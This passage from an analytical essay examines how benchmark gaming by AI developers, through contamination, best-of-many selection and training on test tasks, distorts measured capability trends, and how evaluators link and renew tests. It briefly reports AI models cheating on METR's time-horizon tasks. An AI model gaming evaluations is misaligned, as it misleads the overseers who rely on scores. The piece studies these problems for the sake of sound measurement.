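They then modeled the choice as a game. Each developer picks a contamination level c between 0 and 1, and its payoff is

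m(c − c̄) − kc − Lp(c) − f

The first term is the benefit of being more contaminated than the average rival, whose level is c̄. The second is the damage to the model's general quality. The third is the penalty L for getting caught multiplied by the probability p(c) of getting caught, and f is a fixed cost for anyone who contaminates at all. The rivals' level affects a developer's payoff but not its best choice, because c̄ lowers the payoff by the same amount whatever the developer does. Developers with the same costs and benefits therefore all choose the same level. If contamination is worthwhile at all, they increase it until a little more would raise the expected penalty by as much as it raises the net benefit, so Lp′(c) = m − k.

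Suppose that m is 3, k is 1, L is 2 and f is 0.2, and that the probability of getting caught is c². Every developer then chooses a level of 0.5. None gains an advantage, and each gets a payoff of −1.2, compared with 0 if nobody contaminated. But a developer that stopped alone would get −1.5. Doubling the penalty halves the common level to 0.25. Tripling the penalty ends contamination, because the benefit no longer covers the fixed cost. A modest change in detection or penalties can therefore cause a sudden change in gaming.

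If the same level of contamination adds the same number of points to every score, the ranking stays correct. But the gain is unlikely to be exactly equal across models. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same number of leaked copies of the test. Developers also differ in how much their reputations would suffer, so they may not settle on the same level of contamination.

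Godey and colleagues also deliberately trained versions of their models on the test sets. These models reached competitive scores, but even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the training mix, they only moderately outperformed other open models, and their writing got somewhat worse. Such a limited gain, together with worse writing, would discourage developers from contaminating their training data this heavily.

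Contamination can also increase without anyone intending it. Developers commonly use automatic filters to pick out high-quality web pages for training, and these filters may favor text that looks like exam questions. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions with their solutions among almost 100,000 ordinary web documents and had four filters rank them all. One of them, DCLM, placed all the MMLU and GSM8K questions in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make such leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data.

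The developer of the open models OLMo and OLMo 2 filtered their training data differently, using DCLM only for OLMo 2. The training data contained exact copies of 1% of MMLU questions for OLMo and 24% for OLMo 2. Some of these matches are false alarms, such as questions that read only "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two datasets differ in other ways. Still, this is a large rise in exposure from one generation to the next.

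It is much less clear that the exposure raised scores. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But EuroLLM, which another team trained on different data, scored 6.4 points higher on the same questions, so those questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into almost every model's training data.

### Publishing the best of many

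Testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best requires no special training. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. They also submitted identical copies of a model to the leaderboard. According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, one copy ranked several places above another, although the margins of error overlapped.

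The expected gain follows from the distribution of the highest of N scores. Suppose N equally able versions have independent scores that scatter normally around the same true value. For one version to be the highest at x standard deviations above that value, it must score x and the other N − 1 must score less. Adding up over all x and all N versions gives an expected maximum of

N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

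where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of scoring below x.

| Versions tested | Expected gain (standard deviations of noise) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes, so this noise depends on how many votes a model gets. A model with 1,000 votes against roughly equal opponents has a standard error of about 11 rating points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore gain about 22 points by luck. In early 2026 the top model on the leaderboard won 58% of votes against the 20th, a gap of 56 points, so luck alone could account for about 40% of that gap.

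More votes reduce the advantage, to about 13 points with 3,000 votes per version. It also fades after release if people keep voting. If the published score combines the 1,000 lucky votes with 9,000 new ones, a gain of 22 points shrinks to about 2. By then, though, the company may already have announced its high ranking.

Picking the highest-scoring version is often sensible, because some versions really are better. Suppose the true quality of the 27 versions also varies with a standard deviation of 11 points. The highest-scoring version will score about 31 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. If true quality varies by only 5 points, the lead will be about 24 points and only 17% of it will be real. These shares don't depend on how many versions the company tests. Selection becomes mostly gaming when the versions are nearly alike and the measurements are noisy.

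Testing more versions raises measured improvement only while the number of versions keeps growing. If a company tests 3 versions in one generation and 27 in the next, selection adds an extra 1.15 standard deviations of noise to the new model's score. If it tests 27 again for the generation after that, selection adds nothing further to the measured improvement.

Companies can also publish several nearly identical models and benefit from whichever does best. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* calls this the lottery-ticket effect. Each copy also competes with the company's other models, which may help or hurt them slightly, but the extra chance of winning usually matters more if the model could realistically come first.

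The paper proposes that companies rank their own models when they submit them. If a model that a company ranked lower gets more votes than one it ranked higher, both receive the lower of the two scores. A company that submits two identical copies therefore gains nothing from the second, because neither copy can end up with a higher score than the one the company ranked first. The rule was designed for models that companies publish, so it would not stop a company from testing versions privately and withdrawing the unlucky ones.

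### A more crowded frontier

These incentives grow stronger as models' scores get closer. Raman and colleagues followed 422 models from 59 organizations on the same leaderboard, now called Arena, from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing was not only due to the same few companies releasing more models.

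Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For each additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next leading model improved by about 4.8 points more in that category. Chance explains some of this, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues estimate that it would account for only about 1 of the 4.8 points.

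The ratings cannot show how much of this catching up was genuine. A company that trails in creative writing may improve its model's writing or train the model in the style that voters prefer, and either would narrow the gap. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the convergence.

Whatever its cause, crowding makes it easier to move up a place. In the example with a $5 million prize, halving the gap in ability from four points to two triples the total amount of gaming. That assumes the prize stays the same, which it may not. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service through which people use models from many companies, so being near the top is valuable. But usage also spread out between January 2025 and August 2026, and the effective number of developers sharing it rose 2.7-fold.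 If customers increasingly choose among many good models, first place may be worth less than it was.

### What raises or lowers the gaming share

The share of a score gain that comes from gaming depends on how fast ability grows as well as on how much gaming increases. Suppose that from one generation to the next, greater ability adds 8 points to the score and additional gaming adds 2. Gaming then accounts for 20% of the gain. If ability adds only 2 points in the following generation and additional gaming again adds 2, the share rises to 50%, even though developers have behaved no differently. Scores therefore become a less reliable measure of progress when research slows and a more reliable one when there is a breakthrough.

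Several changes would increase gaming itself. Practice material may become cheaper to produce, perhaps because AI models write it. Rivals may draw closer together while the top places remain just as valuable. Companies may test more versions on noisy leaderboards, or adopt filters that happen to favor test questions. Gaming would decrease with equal tuning, more votes per model, a better chance of catching contamination, and rewards that decline gradually from one place to the next.

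Gaming also has diminishing returns. Practicing for a new school test adds many points at first and few later. Gaming a benchmark works similarly, so its share of new score gains can fall close to zero while scores remain far too high.

As a benchmark ages, the easy gains from practice run out, which lowers the gaming share. But leaked questions also spread and the best models bunch together near the top of the scale, which raises the gaming share. The formal models don't show which effect is larger, because that depends on costs and rewards that companies rarely disclose.

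## What does a shifting balance do to trends in measured capability?

When gaming grows from one model generation to the next, scores rise faster than ability, and when it shrinks, they rise more slowly. Leaving out noise, the score equation gives the gain in score as

ΔS = bΔC + ΔG

The measured trend is the trend in ability multiplied by the test's sensitivity, plus the change in gaming.

### Steady progress that looks like a slowdown

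Suppose ability grows by 10 points in every generation, the sensitivity is 1 and the constant is 0. In the second generation, developers start preparing their models for the benchmark, which adds 8 points to the scores. They prepare the third generation equally hard. Before the fourth, they remove most of the leaked questions from their training data, so gaming adds only 2 points.

| Generation | Ability | Gaming | Score | Gain in ability | Gain in score |
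|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | | |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 68 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 70 | 8 | 78 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 10 | 4 |

Scores rise by 18 points, then 10, then 4 over four model generations, which almost anyone would take for a slowdown. Only the 10-point gain, from the second generation to the third, is accurate, because gaming inflates both of those scores by the same 8 points. Gaming inflates the fourth score by only 2 points, so the last measured gain is 4 points when the real gain is 10.

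A straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 10.6 points per generation, close to the true 10, because the level of gaming was about the same at the end as at the start. The average measured pace over a long period can therefore be roughly right even if every measured change of pace within it is false.

Progress speeds up only when gains get larger from one generation to the next. If gaming adds another 3 points to scores in every generation, progress looks faster than it is, but gaming doesn't make it appear to speed up. Gaming creates a false speed-up only if it adds more points each time than it did the time before. The saw-tooth in school test scores arose in the opposite way, because the gains from preparing for each new test shrank every year.

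Sensitivity can change too. On an S-shaped curve, a small improvement adds about five times as many percentage points to a score of 50% as to a score of 95%, so progress on any single benchmark seems to fade as models approach the top. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write an item's power to separate models as

φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have optimized for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability. An item therefore loses its value when models outgrow it, and also when it leaks, which they expect to happen more often to easy items. In their model this makes scores noisier. They also argue that contamination makes apparent progress diverge from actual progress, but the model does not specify how the bias changes between generations, which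 is what determines whether a trend comes out too steep or too flat.

### Why one series of scores is not enough

The scores 50, 68, 78 and 82 would fit a real slowdown just as well, with abilities of 50, 68, 78 and 82 and no gaming. They would also fit no progress at all, with ability constant at 50 and gaming of 0, 18, 28 and 32. In general, adding any amount to a generation's ability and subtracting b times that amount from its gaming leaves the score unchanged. Each new generation adds one score and two unknowns, so neither a longer series nor more precise scores would separate ability from gaming.

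We could settle the matter by assuming, for instance, that gaming has stayed constant, but that is usually the point in dispute. The alternative is an audit test, which nobody has prepared for. If the models in the example gained 5 points per generation on such a test, the equal gains would show that ability was growing steadily, even if we did not know how sensitive the test was to ability.

### How a capability index works

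Few benchmarks remain useful long enough to show a trend over several years. A *capability index* gets around this by combining many of them into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing them. The method uses no information about release dates or training compute, so it does not assume that newer models are better.

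Only differences on this scale have meaning, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving the Winogrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 73% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. With slopes of 1, the third model is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult. The old model is level with the easy benchmark's difficulty and the new model is 1 unit above the hard one's, so the new model is 4 units above the old one.

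Gaming by one model can distort the comparison between others through such links. Suppose the third model was trained specifically for the easy benchmark and would otherwise have scored 73% on it. Then the benchmarks are really 2 units apart, and the new model is only 3 units above the old one. The index has overstated progress by a third, although neither the old model nor the new one was trained this way. In the real data, many models link the benchmarks, so gaming by one has little effect. But if a whole generation of developers gamed benchmarks in the same way, the effect would not average out.

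By this method, the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, the median was 0.54. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a small group of benchmarks, but this check would not detect gaming that affected most benchmarks.

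Individual scores that don't fit the index are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its overall capability, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming, but heavier preparation for SWE-bench Verified would produce the same pattern.

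### A test for gaming

Ho and colleagues also used the index to look for gaming directly. They separated benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a result from those on which none had. Developers have more reason to prepare for the benchmarks they report, so gaming should make models look more capable on those.

Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the team kept only benchmarks created since 2024, which made the two groups more alike in difficulty. That left nine reported benchmarks to compare with ten unreported ones. The team estimated every model's capability separately from each group. Putting the two estimates on a common scale required one benchmark to appear in both groups, so the team rotated which benchmark was shared and averaged the results.

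Models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The paper calls this a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the team split the benchmarks at random many times. On average, 22% of the splits produced a difference at least as large, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on which benchmark the groups had in common, so the difference was not statistically significant.

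With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a sizable effect. If the differences between random splits are roughly normally distributed, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a difference would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to count as significant. A true difference of 0.12 units would have passed that threshold only about one time in five. The result is compatible both with no gaming and with enough gaming to account for half a year of apparent progress.

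The comparison also misses any gaming that affects both groups. A developer who trains a model on thousands of programming puzzles raises its scores on both reported and unreported programming benchmarks. If practice adds 0.40 units on the reported benchmarks and 0.28 on the others, the measured difference is only 0.12. Developers may also prepare for benchmarks without publishing the results. The comparison covered only recent benchmarks, so it excluded MMLU and GSM8K, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that practice explained nearly all of the newer models' lead at equal compute.

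Some of the 0.12 may reflect real ability rather than gaming, because developers tend to report results in the areas where they have worked hardest, such as mathematics and programming.

The test's most serious limitation for trends is that it gives one average for all the models. The table shows three ways the gap between the two groups of benchmarks could have changed over two years, each with an average of about 0.12. The last column assumes that the gap is entirely due to gaming and that measured progress on the reported benchmarks is 0.55 units a year.

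| Gap at the start | Gap after two years | Actual progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.67 |

The gap distorts the trend only if its size changes over time, and an average gap does not measure that change. The average can be small while the gap is growing quickly, or large and highly significant while the gap stays constant. Estimating the gap separately for older and newer models would help show whether it has changed, but would leave even fewer scores for each estimate.

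### The speed-up since reasoning models

The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, including those released earlier. The top score among reasoning models rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

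If ability had kept growing by 6 points a year and gaming explained the other 8, gaming would have added about 14 points to the index over the 21 months to June 2026. That is nearly five times the 0.12 units in the gaming test, which correspond to about 3 points, judging by the models that appear on both scales. The test could have missed some gaming, for the reasons above, but it would be surprising if it had missed that much. Gaming more plausibly explains a smaller part of the increase. If ability rose by 10 points a year and gaming added 4, progress still sped up, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than the measured 2.3.

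If a change in training brought a single boost from practice, scores would jump once and then rise at the old pace. For gaming to keep scores rising faster for almost two years, it would have to keep growing. That is possible, since new benchmarks keep entering the index and each offers new gains from practice, but it is a stronger assumption than a single boost.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: the index, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, which gives models unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, the best description was two straight lines with a jump between them, one for non-reasoning models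 and one, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The WeirdML V2 measure showed no speed-up.

Counting only record-breaking models as the frontier favors models that were lucky or well prepared for the tests, and this bias grows when companies release models more often. But the broad conclusions held when Epoch AI used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

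The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have set out to improve models' performance in these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Whether the result counts as gaming depends on which ability one wants to measure. The speed-up is probably real for solving well-defined programming problems, but if the index is read as a measure of general ability, part of the speed-up may come from training on the test task.

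WeirdML comes closer to an audit test, because Ho and colleagues found no leading developer that had published a result on it. It also limits models to five attempts without outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasized. But it covers only about a year of models from before the change, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed. One benchmark with such unusual rules is also weak evidence about general ability.

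People can disagree about the shape of even a single series. METR studied Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index as part of an investigation inside the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The data included unreleased models. With public models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise didn't change. dprkay (2026) replotted the same data in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well.

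### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, uses a scale that people can understand. Its trend has steepened. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold per year. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models, or about tenfold growth per year.

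Time horizons grow exponentially, so gaming distorts their trend only if the factor by which it lengthens them changes. If gaming doubles every model's time horizon, the doubling time stays the same. For gaming alone to cut the doubling time from seven months to three and a half, that factor would have to grow 3.3-fold every year. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted its cheating. METR's standard rule counts detected cheating as failure, so an increase in detected cheating makes the trend too flat, while an increase in undetected cheating makes it too steep.

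Noise is a more immediate problem for the latest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every three and a half months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limits. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

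Time horizons and the index largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability on the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each additional unit of capability multiplied the time horizon by about 40, so the 0.12 units from the gaming test would lengthen it by more than half. But both measures rely mostly on self-contained tasks with easily checked answers. Training aimed at such tasks would raise both, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement between less similar measures would be.

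### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a very different kind of measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text kept out of the training data, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Better predictions therefore give a lower loss. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

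OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports models' loss on code from the company's internal software. This measure has no answer format to practice and no scoring program to attack. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. A developer could still lower it without a matching improvement elsewhere by training on more code, which would be a form of training on the test task. Pachocki acknowledges that differences in companies' training data make their losses hard to compare.

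Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the index. The Chinese news site IT之家 lists the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on the index but have almost identical loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 with hardly any difference in loss. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so it doesn't reflect what a model learns from that training. OpenAI makes the same point about written reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without reducing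 its loss. Loss therefore has a sensitivity of about zero as an audit of these gains, and a flat result fits real improvement and gaming equally well.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. The speed-up in the index thus coincided with heavy use of reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks that can be checked automatically, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. It is therefore plausible that training on the test task contributed to the speed-up, but the timing does not show how much.

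*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out the company's internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Preparation for benchmarks is unlikely to have caused this acceleration, so it is good evidence that OpenAI's base models really started to improve faster.

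The cause of the change is less certain. OpenAI credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation to a smaller extent. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years before solving its problems, so that two years of ordinary research took effect almost at once. In that case, part of the steep rise would be delayed progress, and the pace might not last.

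Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not allow for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide an improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the sample of text is small, so he does not rule it out.

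Progress therefore sped up at different times on the two measures, with the index turning upward in 2024 and loss improving sharply only in 2026. The index shows no second speed-up so far. On Epoch AI's trend line, the best score should have reached about 164.5 by mid-August 2026, but no model released by then had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5. This shortfall is well within the normal scatter, and the data end before the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

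If the index continued to rise at its old pace while loss kept falling quickly, there would be several possible explanations. Benchmarks near their ceiling might fail to register the improvement. Gains from reinforcement learning might be shrinking just as those from pretraining grow. Gaming might also be declining, as in the last step of the opening example. In addition, a given drop in loss does not always correspond to the same rise in the index. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a minimum above zero, though its value is unknown. As loss approaches that minimum, OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence.

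Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Such an agreement would give them a reason to manipulate loss, which has so far had few consequences outside the laboratory. According to IT之家, Kaplan warned of this effect, citing Goodhart's law, and added that such limits could push developers toward more reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable.

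### Real work

The most direct way to check benchmarks is to test models on the work that people want done. Epoch AI did this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), grading six recent models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index.

OpenAI gaming benchmarks more than Anthropic could produce this result, but there are other possible explanations. Research and analysis require judgment that the index hardly measures, and Claude may be better at it. Two models can also tie on the index while differing in ability, because its estimates are imprecise. For Claude Fable 5, Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.4 points wide, which equals more than five months of progress at the current rate. The result also comes from one organization's tasks, which are a small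 sample of the world's work.

The 17-point gap is evidence about how two models ranked at one moment. Nobody measured the gap between two models with equal index scores a year earlier, and it might have been 5 points or 30. If Epoch gave the same tasks to GPT-5 and its successors, researchers could compare the gains on real work with the gains on the index, as Koretz and colleagues did with an old school test.

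Companies have records of their own AI use over time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that models at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

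This comparison sets real work against extrapolations as well as measured scores, so some of the gap may come from forecasts that were too optimistic. Four months is also a short period. The tasks probably changed too, because people who see a model improve tend to give it harder work. Its success rate then rises more slowly than its ability, whereas preparing a model for a fixed test makes its score rise faster than its ability.

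## What keeps scores comparable from one model generation to the next?

The tasks in companies' records of real work change along with the models, and benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Benchmark owners replace leaked questions, correct wrong answers and drop tasks that every model solves. Each change can alter what a score means, but leaving a benchmark unchanged gives gaming time to build up. Evaluators therefore need ways to change a test and still compare new models with old ones.

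### Private questions, public design

Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answer keys and scoring rules) private while making its design (the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) public. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, an American college admission test. It keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

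Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI models than when testing students. Testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer's computers, where the developer could store it and later train on it. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, excludes models that may have seen the questions this way.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a private test. Researchers cannot check SEAL's questions for errors, and Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers, so that data may resemble its tests. Some developers may also have more access to a private test than others. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely unpublished, but OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on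 those problems, but it gave OpenAI an opportunity that its rivals lacked.

Private questions protect against contamination, but developers can still train models on the test task, and a public design may make that easier. Giving private questions more weight can also distort the trend in scores. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, doubled the weight of private test sets in its index to 40% to reduce gaming. If gaming had inflated older models' scores and nobody recalculated them with the new weights, progress would look slower than it was.

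### Renewing the questions

Some benchmarks renew their questions on a schedule. LiveBench updates its tasks monthly, using recent material that most models cannot have seen in training. This guards against leaked questions, but developers can still learn what kinds of questions to expect.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models evaluation as a repeated game. In each round, the evaluator draws k tasks at random, publishes the model's average score and reveals the tasks. At first the developer can't predict the tasks, so it does best by improving its model on everything it considers likely, possibly including tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of. As it learns what the evaluator tends to draw, it starts to specialize. With a fixed, published set of tasks, it would have no reason to work on any others, even at the start.

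If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter to society, the loss from this specialization is at most

4B × m/(m + N)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far, N is the number of tasks that matter, and B is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee becomes empty once m reaches a third of N. With 300 tasks, this takes ten rounds if the evaluator reveals ten tasks per round, and 50 rounds if it reveals two.

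Revealing fewer tasks makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over ten tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and its average over two tasks about 14.

New tasks of the same kinds don't solve the problem, because the developer is learning those kinds of task. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can restore the incentive over time by continually adding tasks it had overlooked. But these additions change the test, so a score of 60% this year may mean something different from 60% last year.

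### Linking two versions of a test

Educational testing organizations keep scores comparable across versions of a test by *linking* the versions. They carry some questions, called *anchor items*, from one version to the next. Results on these items show how much of a change in scores comes from the test takers and how much from the test.

Suppose each version has 80 questions of its own and 20 anchor items.

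| | Version's own questions | Anchor items |
|---|---|---|
| Old models on version 1 | 60% | 60% |
| New models on version 2 | 62% | 75% |

The new models seem barely better than the old ones on each version's own questions. They score 15 points higher on the anchor items, so version 2's own questions must be about 13 points harder than version 1's. The evaluator adds 13 points to put version 2 scores on version 1's scale, which raises the new models' score to 75%. In practice, evaluators make this adjustment on a scale such as log-odds.

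Now suppose five anchor items have leaked, and the new models get all five right but still only 75% of the other 15. This raises their anchor score to 81% and the measured gain from 15 points to 21, even though nobody has seen version 2's own questions. The evaluator also concludes that those questions are 19 points harder than version 1's instead of 13, so every later model's score is 6 points too high. Progress after the switch to version 2 looks right, but the jump at the switch is too large. Another leak before version 3 would add another false jump.

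Evaluators can drop anchor items that have become much easier than the rest, as researchers have proposed for school tests. That works if only a few items have leaked, but if most have, the ones that haven't leaked look like the exceptions. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method that needs only the anchor set as a whole to stay stable, so one item can become easier if another becomes harder. Leaks only make items easier, so their effects don't cancel out. The method also gives more weight to anchor items with more responses, because their difficulty is better known, but those may be the items that have been in use the longest and have had the most time to leak.

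Evaluators can also link two versions of an AI benchmark by giving both to the same models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares seven models' time horizons on METR's old and new task collections. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old collection corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of seven months on the old collection would be 5.8 months on the new one. A chart that switched between them without a correction would show progress speeding up even if its pace had not changed.

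When an evaluator links two versions of a benchmark by running old models on both, any gaming in the old models' scores carries over to later models. If leaked questions added 6 points to all the old models' scores on the old version, but their scores on the new version are accurate, the new version looks 6 points harder than it is. Later models then get 6 extra points when the evaluator converts their scores to the old scale. Every score on that scale is 6 points too high, but the trend across generations is still correct.

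Linking cannot make two different tests equivalent. MMLU-Pro has different questions from MMLU, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so a model could improve much more on one than on the other. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found six models with scores on both, but treats the comparison as a stress test, not as a link between two forms of the same test. It recommends deliberately choosing the models or questions common to both tests from across the range of scores and from different model families.

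Linking scores through questions also requires results for each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish these. Many benchmarks provide only averages, so Ho and colleagues built their capability index from averages. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index.

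*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) addresses comparability across model generations by giving less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble those of many others. It also limits the influence of scores far from what a model's other results predict. This limit would reduce the effect of heavy preparation for a single benchmark, but not the effect of preparation that raises most scores a little.

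### Correcting a benchmark

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released version 2 in June, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw the same pattern on a smaller scale in August, when it improved the grading of several tests in its index.

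Correcting a benchmark's answer key can change the measured gain between model generations even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose a third of the answers in the key are wrong, so no model gets credit for those questions. An old model that can solve 30% of the questions scores 20%, and a new model that can solve 60% scores 40%. Correcting the key raises the scores to 30% and 60%, so the new model's lead grows from 20 points to 30. If the evaluator rescored only the new model, it would seem to have gained 40 points.

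Epoch AI has rescored a selection of notable older models on version 2, so those can be compared fairly. Rescoring becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model that only it can run.

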